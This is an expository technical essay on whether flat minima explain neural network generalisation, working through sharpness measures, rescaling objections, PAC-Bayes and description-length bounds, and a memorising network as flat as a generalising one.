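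If training stopped before reaching a minimum, worst-case sharpness at a small radius ρ measures mostly slope. The gradient is not zero, so it raises the worst-case loss by about ρ times its length, which for small ρ is much more than curvature adds. At (1, 1.1) in the toy network, where the loss is only 0.01, a radius of ρ = 0.01 gives a rise of about 0.0030 from the gradient and 0.0002 from the curvature. To limit this problem in their CIFAR-10 comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only models with at most 1% training error. Average-case sharpness avoids it because the gradient term cancels in the average.

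### Multiplying one layer and dividing the next

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) presents the strongest objection to these measures. It uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by α and divide all the weights in the next layer by α without changing the network's output on any input. Its training loss, test loss and test error also stay the same.

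Its Hessian does change. The second derivatives within the first of these layers shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second grow by α². The table shows this for the toy network with α = 10, which takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Top eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Average-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0201 | 1.0002 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0214 | 1.0004 |

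The worst case is so bad at (10, 0.1) because a nudge of 0.1 can set b to zero, after which the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. Dinh and colleagues use the same idea in their general proof. They shrink one layer until a nudge of length ρ can set its weights to zero, after which the network gives the same output for every input.

They also show that looking at more of the Hessian's eigenvalues doesn't help. In a deeper network, rescaling can make most of the nonzero eigenvalues as large as we like if one of the layers is small enough. An older definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. That volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it can't distinguish between them. In the toy network, the region is a strip along the curve ab = 1, which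 gets thinner as a grows but still has infinite area. Their construction doesn't apply to one variant of worst-case sharpness, which searches only a random subset of directions.

### Which claims the objection refutes

The objection refutes the ranking claim for raw sharpness over all possible weight settings. Suppose four ReLU networks have any test errors. Rescaling can raise the sharpness of each to any value above its minimum, so we can put them in any order of sharpness and get any possible Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error, from −1 to 1. For the same reason, no rule of the form "a network with sharpness above 100 will do badly" can be right in general.

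Sharpness could still correctly rank the networks that training produces by how well they generalise. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is 200, so gradient descent cannot stay there with a learning rate of 0.1 and would need one below 0.01. Ordinary training may rarely reach the rescaled networks in the proof, and only measurements on trained networks can show whether sharpness ranks trained networks well.

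Rescaling doesn't refute the one-sided claim, that the flattest solutions do well, in plain ReLU networks either. The trace in the toy network is 2(a² + b²), which cannot go below 4 if ab = 1. Rescaling can make a good network very sharp, but it cannot make a bad one as flat as we like. In this part of their paper, Dinh and colleagues construct only sharp networks that generalise well, which the one-sided claim allows.

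A bound that increases with sharpness also still holds, though it becomes very loose for the rescaled copies. Since all copies have the same test loss, we can compute the bound for the flattest one and apply it to the rest. Rescaling doesn't refute the training claim either, but it makes the claim harder to test. A penalty on the trace could move the toy network from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), cutting its sharpness by a factor of 50 without changing any output. A fall in sharpness during training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything different.

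Normalisation further weakens the one-sided claim. Weight normalisation writes each weight vector w as a scale s times a direction v/‖v‖, and training adjusts s and v. Multiplying v by 10 leaves w unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. We can therefore make any weight-normalised network as flat as we like in v, even one that has memorised its training set. Batch normalisation, which is more common and rescales the signals between layers, has a similar effect on the weights before it. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a link between flatness and generalisation is meaningless unless we specify how the network represents its weights.

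### Nudging each weight in proportion to its size

The most popular reply is adaptive sharpness, which dates from 2021. It scales the nudge to each weight by the size of that weight, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the average case, the nudge to weight wᵢ has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. In the worst case, the limit ρ applies to the relative nudges δᵢ/|wᵢ|. For small radii the average-case rise is then

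½ρ² · Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the worst case at a minimum, we multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ| and take ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of the resulting matrix.

In the toy network at (1, 1), the sum is 1·2 + 1·2 = 4. At (10, 0.1) it is 100·0.02 + 0.01·200 = 4. Every entry of the adjusted matrix is 2 at both points, so its top eigenvalue is also 4 at both. These values match because the same percentage changes in the weights have the same effect on the outputs before and after rescaling. For example, raising both weights by 10% takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). Both products are 1.21, so both losses are 0.0441.

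Andriushchenko and colleagues check that this also works for modern architectures. Adaptive sharpness stays the same under the rescalings that batch normalisation allows, and under those in the attention layers of transformers, the design behind most language models. The invariance is only approximate for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that transformers often use. The 2017 objection, which is about multiplying and dividing weights, therefore doesn't seem to apply to adaptive sharpness.

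### Invariant measures from 2026

Other replies try to remove the dependence on how a network is parameterised more generally. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights change. At a minimum, a smooth change of weights that preserves the outputs transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

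That proof applies to the true Fisher matrix, which is too large to compute for a network of practical size. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only an estimate of its diagonal. They say this estimate is not exactly invariant, and it did change when they rescaled the layers, though much less than the raw trace. They also derive a bound on the generalisation gap. Sharpness is in the denominator of their formula, so the bound shrinks as sharpness grows, although they describe it as growing. It therefore does not support their conclusion that flat minima generalise better.

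*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all weight settings connected by symmetries as a single point and measures the curvature of the loss on the space of these points. In the toy network with positive weights, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) become one point, leaving only the coordinate c = ab. The loss is (c − 1)², which has curvature 2. For squared error and an exact fit, Miyagawa proves that this flatness measure equals the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output, measured in the reduced space.

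With this approach, we still have to choose how to measure distance in that space. If the correct answer is 5 instead of 1, the loss is (c − 5)². Its curvature at the minimum is 2 if we measure distance in c, but 50 if we measure it in the logarithm of c. Rescaling the weights changes neither value, so invariance alone is not enough to choose between them. Miyagawa also notes that cross-entropy adds a term that makes the formula fail, and that the evidence so far is limited. The test of the generalisation bound used 25 training points and drew the test points from small neighbourhoods around them.

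A different idea is to ignore the overall size of the curvature. In *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026), the argument is that the trace mostly reflects the many medium-sized eigenvalues, that the top eigenvalue reflects only the largest, and that how unevenly the curvature is spread is what matters. Their measure divides each eigenvalue of one layer's Hessian by the sum, which gives shares pᵢ, and then computes

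(1/(α − 1)) · ln Σᵢ pᵢ^α

where α is a constant they choose, often 0.5. Rescaling a layer multiplies its whole Hessian by a constant, which leaves the shares unchanged.

With α = 0.5, a minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 has a Rényi sharpness of −0.18, and one with curvatures 60 and 60 has −0.69, so the even one counts as flatter. But a minimum with curvatures 6,000 and 6,000 also has −0.69, so Rényi sharpness is very different from the usual idea of sharpness as the rise in loss after a small change to the weights. Its invariance to rescaling also holds only for one layer at a time.

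### A symmetry that adaptive sharpness misses

Classifiers have another symmetry, which involves adding to the weights instead of multiplying them. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. If we add the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class, every score for a given input changes by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

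Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that adding this vector changes an approximation of relative flatness but not the exact measure. Relative flatness scales the curvature of a layer by the size of its weights. The approximation is an upper bound on the exact measure and contains the squared size of the last-layer weights, which the added vector can make as large as we like. Two copies of the same classifier can therefore have different values of the approximation, so it is not a function of the network's outputs.

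A classifier with two classes, a single feature with value 1, and class weights of 0 and 0.693 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Its exact relative flatness is 0.107, and the approximation gives 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities and the exact value unchanged, but the approximation rises to about 95. Adaptive sharpness has the same problem. The sum Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ rises from 0.107 to about 48 because the weights are larger and the Hessian is the same.

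Subtracting the average class weight from every class before measuring fixes this. Here that gives −0.347 and 0.347, and the approximation falls to 0.107. Opazo also shows that the problem can arise without large artificial shifts. Fixing one class's weights at zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the approximation on average compared with centring the weights.

The mistake matters when people use the approximation for more than description. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, a penalty based on it pushed copies of the same classifier towards different predictions, while a penalty based on the centred version kept them together. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation to guarantee how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. Opazo finds a separate error in that paper,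 similar to the problem of measuring sharpness away from a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients for individual examples add up to zero, but each may be far from zero. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss on one of them rose over 210 times as much as the formula allowed.

### Confident networks look flat

Even a sharpness measure that is unaffected by any change of weights that leaves the outputs the same can depend on the size of a classifier's scores, which can change without changing the predicted labels. Cross-entropy gets flatter as the scores grow. For a model with one weight w and one training example whose margin is w, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) and its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. Between w = 2 and w = 10, the predicted label stays the same, but the curvature falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, a factor of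 about 2,300, and adaptive sharpness, w²p(1 − p), falls from 0.42 to 0.0045.

Scaling up a network's scores changes its outputs, so even a sharpness measure that is invariant to rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next can change. Training for longer after reaching zero training error can keep increasing the scores, which makes the network look steadily flatter although its test error stays the same. Weight decay holds the scores down, so it can make a network look sharper even if it improves test performance.

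Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this by dividing each input's scores (logits) by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41 and become 2.83, 0.71 and 0.71. Scores of 20, 5 and 5 become the same numbers. Multiplying the last layer by a constant then doesn't change sharpness.

However, logit normalisation discards information about the network's confidence. With ten classes, the normalised probability of the correct label can never exceed about 0.76, no matter how confident the network is. This does not matter for predicting test error, which depends only on the predicted labels, but it makes test cross-entropy harder to predict, because two networks that differ only in how overconfident they are will have the same normalised sharpness and different test losses.

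### An invariant number can still be the wrong one

A measure can be unaffected by rescaling the weights and still not predict generalisation, since any constant is also unaffected. The Fisher-based measure can be nearly constant. Under squared error, if we compute the Fisher matrix on the training inputs, the Hessian at any exact fit is twice the Fisher matrix. Leaving out the directions that have no effect on the training outputs, tr(G⁻¹H) is then twice the number of remaining directions, which in an overparameterised network is usually the number of training examples. A network that has learned the pattern and one that has memorised the training data would then get the same value. Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy, where the two matrices need not be proportional, so their measure can vary. Even so, when they varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the run with the lowest sharpness had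 the worst test accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training.

Invariant measures can also conflict. Andriushchenko and colleagues study diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input coordinate by a product uᵢvᵢ and add up the results. The toy network is essentially the case with one coordinate. Rescaling uᵢ and vᵢ in opposite directions leaves the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ unchanged. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, every invariant version of sharpness they consider is a function of those products alone, but the function depends on how we scale the nudges and whether we average.

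| Version of adaptive sharpness | What it measures | β = (3, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced scaling, average case | sum of \|βᵢ\| | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced scaling, worst case | largest \|βᵢ\| | 3 | 1 |
| Scaling by weight size, average case | sum of βᵢ² | 9 | 4 |

(3, 0, 0, 0) is flatter by the measure in the top row, and (1, 1, 1, 1) is flatter by the other two. All three pass the rescaling test. The sum of absolute values predicts test error well if the true pattern involves only a few input coordinates, while the largest value is better if the pattern involves nearly all of them about equally. When the researchers trained 200 such networks on a task with few relevant coordinates, the average-case and worst-case versions could rank them in opposite orders, and the best version reached a tau of only about 0.8. The right measure therefore depends on the data, and nobody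 knows in advance which one suits image or language data.

Bennett (2026), in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, goes further and argues that flatness cannot cause good generalisation, because rescaling the weights can make a minimum flatter without changing any prediction. Bennett instead proposes weakness, which an earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), defines as the number of ways of completing a statement. Roughly, a weak rule restricts the possible labels no more than it has to. With eight possible inputs and two labels, a rule that fixes the labels of four inputs is compatible with 16 complete labellings, while a rule that fixes all eight is compatible with one. Weakness depends on what a network does, so rescaling that leaves its predictions unchanged cannot affect it.

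Rescaling shows that raw sharpness is an unreliable measure, but whatever makes trained networks flat might still help them generalise. Real causes often matter less when there is more data, especially on an easy task where almost every network ends up with low error. An advantage linked to batch size could therefore have a real cause even though it shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000.

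Bennett also compared 100 networks with the same architecture, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness, so flatter networks tended to generalise better, as the flat-minima view predicts. With 100 networks, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference in their strength could well be due to chance.

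## The arguments that flat solutions should do better on new data

The case for flat minima is largely theoretical, and each of the main arguments depends on a premise that can be false. The simplest argument compares a network's training loss and test loss as functions of its weights.

### Moving the loss curve sideways

Consider again the one-weight network whose training loss has a wide valley of curvature 1 around w = 0 and a narrow valley of curvature 100 around w = 5, and falls to zero in both. The test loss is a different curve because it is computed on different examples. Suppose it has exactly the same shape but lies 0.1 further to the right. Training to the bottom of either valley then leaves the weight 0.1 from the bottom of the matching test valley. The test loss is 0.005 in the wide valley and 0.5 in the narrow one, so the flat minimum does much better.

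Suppose instead that the test loss is the training loss plus a slowly varying curve, with a height of 0.3 around w = 0 and 0.05 around w = 5. The test loss is then 0.3 at the flat minimum and 0.05 at the sharp one, so the sharp minimum does better. The curvature of the training loss does not affect this result. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, contrast these two cases and point out that the sideways shift has no principled justification.

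The test loss can always be written as the training loss plus a generalisation gap that depends on the weights. A sideways shift is the special case in which this gap grows quickly wherever the training loss is steep, so the argument needs a reason to expect real gaps to behave that way. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explicitly state a similar premise, the "closeness assumption" that every minimum of the training error lies near weights that would also be likely after training on all the data.

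Even when the shift is real, it need not be equally large in both valleys. Linear regression with one weight shows this. Let each label be the true weight times the input, plus noise with standard deviation s, and let the loss be half the squared error. The curvature h is then the average squared input. With N examples, the noise moves the training minimum away from the true weight by a typical distance of s/√(Nh), so a steeper valley shifts less. The expected extra test loss is

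½h · s²/(Nh) = s²/(2N)

which doesn't depend on h. With s = 1 and N = 100, the shift is 0.1 for a curvature of 1 and 0.01 for a curvature of 100, and both cost 0.005. Flatness gives no advantage here, although the test loss really is a shifted copy of the training loss.

Chen and colleagues suggest that sharpness measures how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its input. They show that low trace sharpness limits this sensitivity for networks that fit the data almost exactly under squared error. The limit also depends on the size of the weights and inputs, so two equally flat networks can have different limits.

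### Storing the weights with fewer digits

Another argument concerns how precisely we have to specify a network's weights. A small rounding error raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum, so each weight needs more digits there than at a flat one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argue in *Flat Minima* that a flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, which makes the network simpler and less likely to overfit. This relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the data encoded with its help.

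They describe a simple code. Sender and receiver agree on a range that contains the weight. The sender cuts the range in half, writes one bit to say which half the weight is in, and repeats until the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance. Suppose the range is −8 to 8 and the weight is 3.3. If the network still works when the weight is off by up to 1, four bits (upper, lower, upper, upper) are enough, leaving the interval from 3 to 4. If the tolerance is only 1/64, the code needs ten bits.

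With 100 such weights, the flat network takes 400 bits and the sharp one 1,000, plus a few bits to state the precision. If both networks fit 1,000 training examples perfectly after rounding, these lengths and the bound with prior weights that Wilson uses imply, with 95% confidence, that the true error is below about 29% for the flat network and about 70% for the sharp one.

The result depends on the code. Repeated halving uses the same number of bits for intervals of equal width anywhere in the range, which amounts to assuming that all weights between −8 and 8 are equally plausible in advance. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution instead, so weights near zero take fewer bits than large ones. The number of bits for an interval is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability.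 The table compares two weights under both codes, with a standard deviation of 1 for the Gaussian.

| Weight | Tolerance | Bits with repeated halving | Bits with the Gaussian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 | about 30 |
| 0.3 | 1/64 | 10 | about 7 |

The weight with the larger tolerance takes fewer bits to describe than the other weight under one code, but many more under the second code. So flatness shortens the description only if we hold the rest of the code fixed, and a network with large weights can be flat and still be complicated.

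Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say that their method doesn't need a good prior over weights because it uses a prior over input-output functions. It still needs an assumption about which functions are likely. They accept the no-free-lunch argument and give the usual reply that the real world seems to favour solutions with low complexity.

They also tested the idea by training networks to have both low error and large tolerances. On a task with 200 noisy examples, where the best possible error rate was 9.27%, ten ordinary networks ended up 1.2 percentage points above it on average, compared with less than 0.1 points for ten flat ones. The correct rule used only one of the two inputs, and flat training had switched off all but one of the hidden units. This is decent evidence that the method finds simple networks when a simple network is correct, though the test was small and very favourable to the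 method.

### A bound with sharpness and distance in it

Hinton and van Camp go further and let the sender choose each weight at random from its tolerated range. The random choice uses extra bits, but a receiver who can repeat the training can work out the range and recover those bits, so they do not count towards the message length. The net length is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much information it takes to get from one probability distribution to another.

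The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of guarantees for networks with random weights. They involve two distributions over weights. The prior P must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The posterior Q may depend on the data, and here it consists of the trained weights w plus random noise with standard deviation ρ on each weight. Neyshabur and colleagues use a version that, for error rates and N training examples, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

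average true error under noise ≤ training error at w + expected sharpness + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2N/δ)) / N)

Expected sharpness is average-case sharpness, here measured on the training error. If the prior is centred on some weights w₀ with the same standard deviation ρ, the KL term is

KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2ρ²)

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior. A flat solution therefore gets a good guarantee only if it is also near w₀, relative to the amount of noise it tolerates.

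The table gives two invented networks, both with zero training error on 50,000 examples, with ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

| | Flatter network | Sharper network |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in training error under noise | 1% | 5% |
| Distance from the centre of the prior | 10 | 1 |
| KL term | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Square-root term | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Bound on the true error | 317% | 37% |

The flatter network has a useless bound because it is ten times as far from w₀. To match the other network's square-root term, it would have to tolerate ten times as much noise, ρ = 0.1. Flatness under very small noise does little to improve this bound, because almost any network has low sharpness when ρ is small enough, and the KL term then becomes enormous.

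Making the noise on each weight proportional to its size, as adaptive sharpness does, removes the distance term only with a prior that depends on the trained weights, which the theorem does not allow. If the noise is α times the weight and a prior centred on zero has the same spread, each weight adds 1/(2α²) to the KL divergence. The total is then the same for every network with the same number of weights, so only their adaptive sharpness differs. Even if this prior were allowed, the bound would be useless, because the total is about 82 million for 1.65 million weights and α = 0.1.

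Even when the bound is small, it covers only the average error of the noisy networks around w, so the trained network itself could do worse than its neighbours on new data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, say that getting from a bound on the noisy networks to one on the trained network may require additional structure.

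Dziugaite and Roy were the first to get useful numbers from such a bound for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the centre and the amount of noise on each weight to make the bound as small as possible, with the prior centred on the random initial weights. For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 and the bound on the error was 16.1%, while the noisy network's test error was about 3.4%. The bound also passes the random-label test, because when they trained a similar network on random labels, the KL divergence was 201,131 and the bound was 135%, which guarantees nothing.

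### A true bound can rank networks badly

A network with a bound of 22% can have a lower true error than one with a bound of 16%, because each true error can be anywhere below its bound. Among Dziugaite and Roy's six networks trained on true labels, the one with the smallest bound (16.1%) had a test error of 1.8%, and the one with the largest bound (22.3%) had a test error of 1.5%. Kendall's tau between the bound and the test error, counting ties as zero, is −0.47 for the trained networks and −0.07 for the noisy networks, which are the ones the bound applies to. Six networks are too few to conclude that the bound ranks networks backwards, but there is no sign that it ranks them correctly.

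Some researchers still mistakenly read a bound as a ranking. Ahmed and colleagues do so by treating the distance from the starting weights as a constant. That distance is constant while we choose the amount of noise for one network, but it differs between networks, so it can't be left out when comparing them.

Dinh and colleagues also trace the problem with flat minima to the KL argument. Rescaling a network's layers changes both its sharpness and its distance from a fixed prior, so sharpness alone is misleading.

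### Adding the missing term

For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues recommended considering sharpness together with the size of the weights. In some of their comparisons, networks trained on random labels were less sharp than networks trained on true ones, so sharpness alone would wrongly predict that the random-label networks generalise better. But at the same expected sharpness, the random-label networks had larger weights relative to the noise added to the weights to measure sharpness.

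They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, and test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness again tracked test error poorly, while sharpness combined with weight size tracked it better. The combined measure failed when they widened a small network for MNIST, because it stopped falling beyond 128 hidden units while test error kept falling.

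Neyshabur and colleagues say the bound is not tight, so they did not trust its exact formula and plotted its two terms separately. Jiang and colleagues later combined the terms into single numbers and got average taus of only 0.360 and 0.398. These changed little when they left out the size of the weights.

Cheng and colleagues again kept the terms separate, and found that the choice of the second term matters a lot. When they pooled CIFAR-10 networks of four architectures, the network with both a lower adaptive Hessian trace and smaller weights still had the larger generalisation gap in 65.6% of pairs. When they replaced the size of the weights with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, the figure fell to 4.1%.

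They describe output size as a rough stand-in for a KL divergence between functions instead of between weights, which would avoid the problems with rescaling. But they measure the generalisation gap as a difference in cross-entropy, and overconfidence also widens that difference, so part of the improvement might not come from a better measure of complexity.

*Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses a PAC-Bayes analysis to derive a sharpness measure that accounts for the scale of the weights. This measure separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels more clearly than the trace of the Hessian. In larger models with normalisation layers, the trace could not separate them at all.

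### Large basins are easier to hit

Another argument models training as drawing all the weights at random from a prior and redrawing until the network fits the training set. The chance of ending in a particular basin is then proportional to its volume, weighted by the prior. Small differences in width compound in many dimensions. If one basin is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, times as large. Whether the basins of real networks differ this much has to be measured.

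Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that stochastic gradient descent behaves somewhat like this, finding good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. Even if training favours large basins, we still need a reason to expect solutions in them to do well on new data.

Bad classifiers rarely fit many examples by luck. If a classifier's true error is above 10%, its chance of fitting 1,000 examples is at most 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46. The bad weight settings that fit the data therefore take up at most that share of the prior on average over possible training sets, and at most 20 times that share with 95% probability. If all the settings that fit, good and bad, take up 10^−30 of the prior, then fewer than one in 10^14 of them is bad, and random search will almost certainly find a good one.

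This argument depends on the total volume of all the solutions that fit the training set. It doesn't show that the largest basin generalises better than the others. A single flat basin could still generalise badly if it takes up only a tiny part of that volume.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) proves a more general version. The Gibbs algorithm draws weights at random with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−β · training loss). When β is zero, the data have no effect on the draw, and as β grows, the draws concentrate on the weights with the lowest training loss. Some versions of stochastic gradient descent with added noise approach this distribution if they run long enough.

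Maurer's bound gets tighter as the prior volume of weights with similar or lower training loss grows. If a positive volume V of weights reaches the lowest possible loss, and the network we draw fits perfectly, then for losses between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ (ln(1/V) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and V = e^−100 (about 4 × 10^−44), the bound is 1.1%. Maurer estimates that the prior volume needed to explain a 1% test error on MNIST from 10,000 examples is about that small. So the bound can be useful even when good solutions are rare. But when V is this small, nobody can estimate it by drawing random weights and counting how many fit.

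The formula agrees with the simpler bounds for finite classes. If the prior gives equal weight to a million classifiers and only one fits, ln(1/V) is ln 1,000,000, as in the bound that counts classifiers. If 1,000 fit, ln(1/V) falls to ln 1,000, even though the algorithm still returns one. For random labels, Maurer shows that the volume of weights with low training loss must be small and shrinks as the training set grows.

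This approach also avoids the rescaling objection. If we change how we write the weights, the prior has to change in the same way, so every region keeps the same prior volume. But the prior now determines how large a region is, so a region that looks wide in the weights themselves may have almost no prior volume.

Maurer says that the theorem supports the belief in flat minima only to some extent, because it does not cover individual minima. The theorem also depends on the randomness of the Gibbs algorithm, so it does not explain how a deterministic method such as plain gradient descent finds solutions that generalise. Theorems that do cover gradient-based training need assumptions about particular architectures.

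## Two networks with equal training loss and equal sharpness, one of which has learned nothing

Maurer's theorem covers networks drawn at random, not individual minima, so a particular flat solution could still generalise badly. Wen and colleagues prove that some do, using two networks that fit the same training set exactly with the lowest possible trace sharpness. One gives the right answer on every possible input, while the other is a lookup table that outputs zero for every input outside the training set.

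Each input x is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer y is the product of the first two, x₁x₂. The other d − 2 numbers do not affect y. All 2^d inputs are equally likely, and the training set contains n distinct inputs. The loss is the squared error.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ is a list of d weights, aⱼ is an output weight and bⱼ is a bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. A neuron fires on an input if wⱼ·x + bⱼ is above zero, and otherwise contributes nothing. A large negative bias makes a neuron fire only on inputs that match its weights very closely, which is what makes the lookup table possible.

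### One neuron per example

For each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), the memorising network has one neuron with

wᵢ = r·xᵢ, bᵢ = −r(d − 1), aᵢ = yᵢ/r

where r is a positive number that we can choose. On its own example, the weighted sum is rd, because each of the d coordinates agrees and contributes r. Adding the bias leaves r, and multiplying by yᵢ/r gives yᵢ, the correct answer.

On any other input, at least one coordinate disagrees. Each disagreement lowers the weighted sum by 2r, so the total is at most r(d − 2) − r(d − 1) = −r, and the neuron doesn't fire. The network therefore fits the training set exactly and outputs 0 everywhere else.

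Wen and colleagues use a more general version that also works for inputs that are not lists of signs, provided the training inputs are extreme points, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others. A flat plane can then separate each example from the rest, and a neuron with large enough weights fires only on a small region around its example. Distinct corners of a cube have this property, as do distinct points on a sphere. Their theorem also covers deeper networks with a bias in the first layer.

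### Four neurons for the whole rule

The generalising network has one neuron for each combination of signs (s, t) that the first two coordinates can have:

w = r·(s, t, 0, …, 0), b = −r, a = st/r

If x₁ = s and x₂ = t, the weighted sum is 2r, the bias reduces it to r, and the output is st, which equals x₁x₂. If one sign differs, the sum after the bias is −r, and if both differ it is −3r, so the neuron doesn't fire in either case. Exactly one of the four neurons fires on each input, so the network always outputs x₁x₂.

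So in both networks, exactly one neuron fires on each training example, and its value is r. The next calculation shows that trace sharpness depends on nothing else about the hidden layer.

### Why no exact fit has a lower trace

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to all the weights and biases. The Hessian of the squared error on that example has two parts. One is 2gᵢgᵢᵀ, and the other is the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ times a matrix of second derivatives. At an exact fit the error is zero, so only the gradient part is left, and

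tr(H) = (2/n) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

For a single example, let zⱼ be the value of neuron j when it fires. The output changes at rate zⱼ with respect to the output weight aⱼ, at rate aⱼ times the input with respect to the weights wⱼ, and at rate aⱼ with respect to the bias. The squared length of the input is d, so

‖g‖² = Σ zⱼ² + (d + 1) · Σ aⱼ²

where both sums run over the neurons that fire. Since p² + q² is never less than 2pq, this is at least 2√(d + 1) · √(Σzⱼ²) · √(Σaⱼ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two square roots is at least |Σ aⱼzⱼ|, which is the size of the output and therefore equals |y| = 1. So every exact fit has ‖g‖² ≥ 2√(d + 1) on every example, and

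tr(H) ≥ 4√(d + 1)

For both constructions, z = r and a = ±1/r, so ‖g‖² = r² + (d + 1)/r². This reaches the minimum when r² = √(d + 1). Wen and colleagues print r = (d² + 1)^(1/4) for the four-neuron network, but their own condition for the minimum gives (d + 1)^(1/4).

### Eight coordinates and 64 examples

With d = 8 there are 256 possible inputs, and the minimum trace is 4√9 = 12, reached at r² = 3. (The printed formula would give about 18.4.) Suppose the training set has 64 of the inputs, leaving 192 unseen. One training example might be (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1), with y = −1. Its neuron in the memorising network has weights of ±1.73, a bias of −12.12 and an output weight of −0.58. On this example, the neuron's pre-activation is 13.86 − 12.12 = 1.73, and the output is −1. If any one coordinate changes sign, the pre-activation is 10.39 − 12.12 = −1.73 and the neuron doesn't fire.

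The table compares the two networks. The rows for training loss, trace and unseen inputs come from the theorems of Wen and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated directly from the same weights.

| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 64 | 4 |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Trace | 12 | 12 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.1875 | at least 2 |
| Adaptive sharpness, average case (Σ w²H) | 116 | 8 |
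| Adaptive sharpness, worst case (top eigenvalue) | 1.81 | at least 2 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | about 10,965 | about 37 |
| Correct on the 192 unseen inputs | 0 | 192 |

The two networks have the same trace and the same average-case sharpness over a range of radii. Random nudges of standard deviation 0.1 raise the loss by about 0.061 in both. This is because each example depends on one neuron with the same value and the same output weight in both networks, and nudges this small almost never make another neuron fire.

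The top eigenvalue is more than ten times lower for the memorising network, so choosing the network with the lower value picks the wrong one. In the memorising network, no two examples share a neuron, so their gradients have no nonzero entries in common. The trace splits evenly into 64 eigenvalues of 12/64 = 0.1875, and a small nudge of a given size raises the loss no more when it is concentrated on one example than when it is spread over several.

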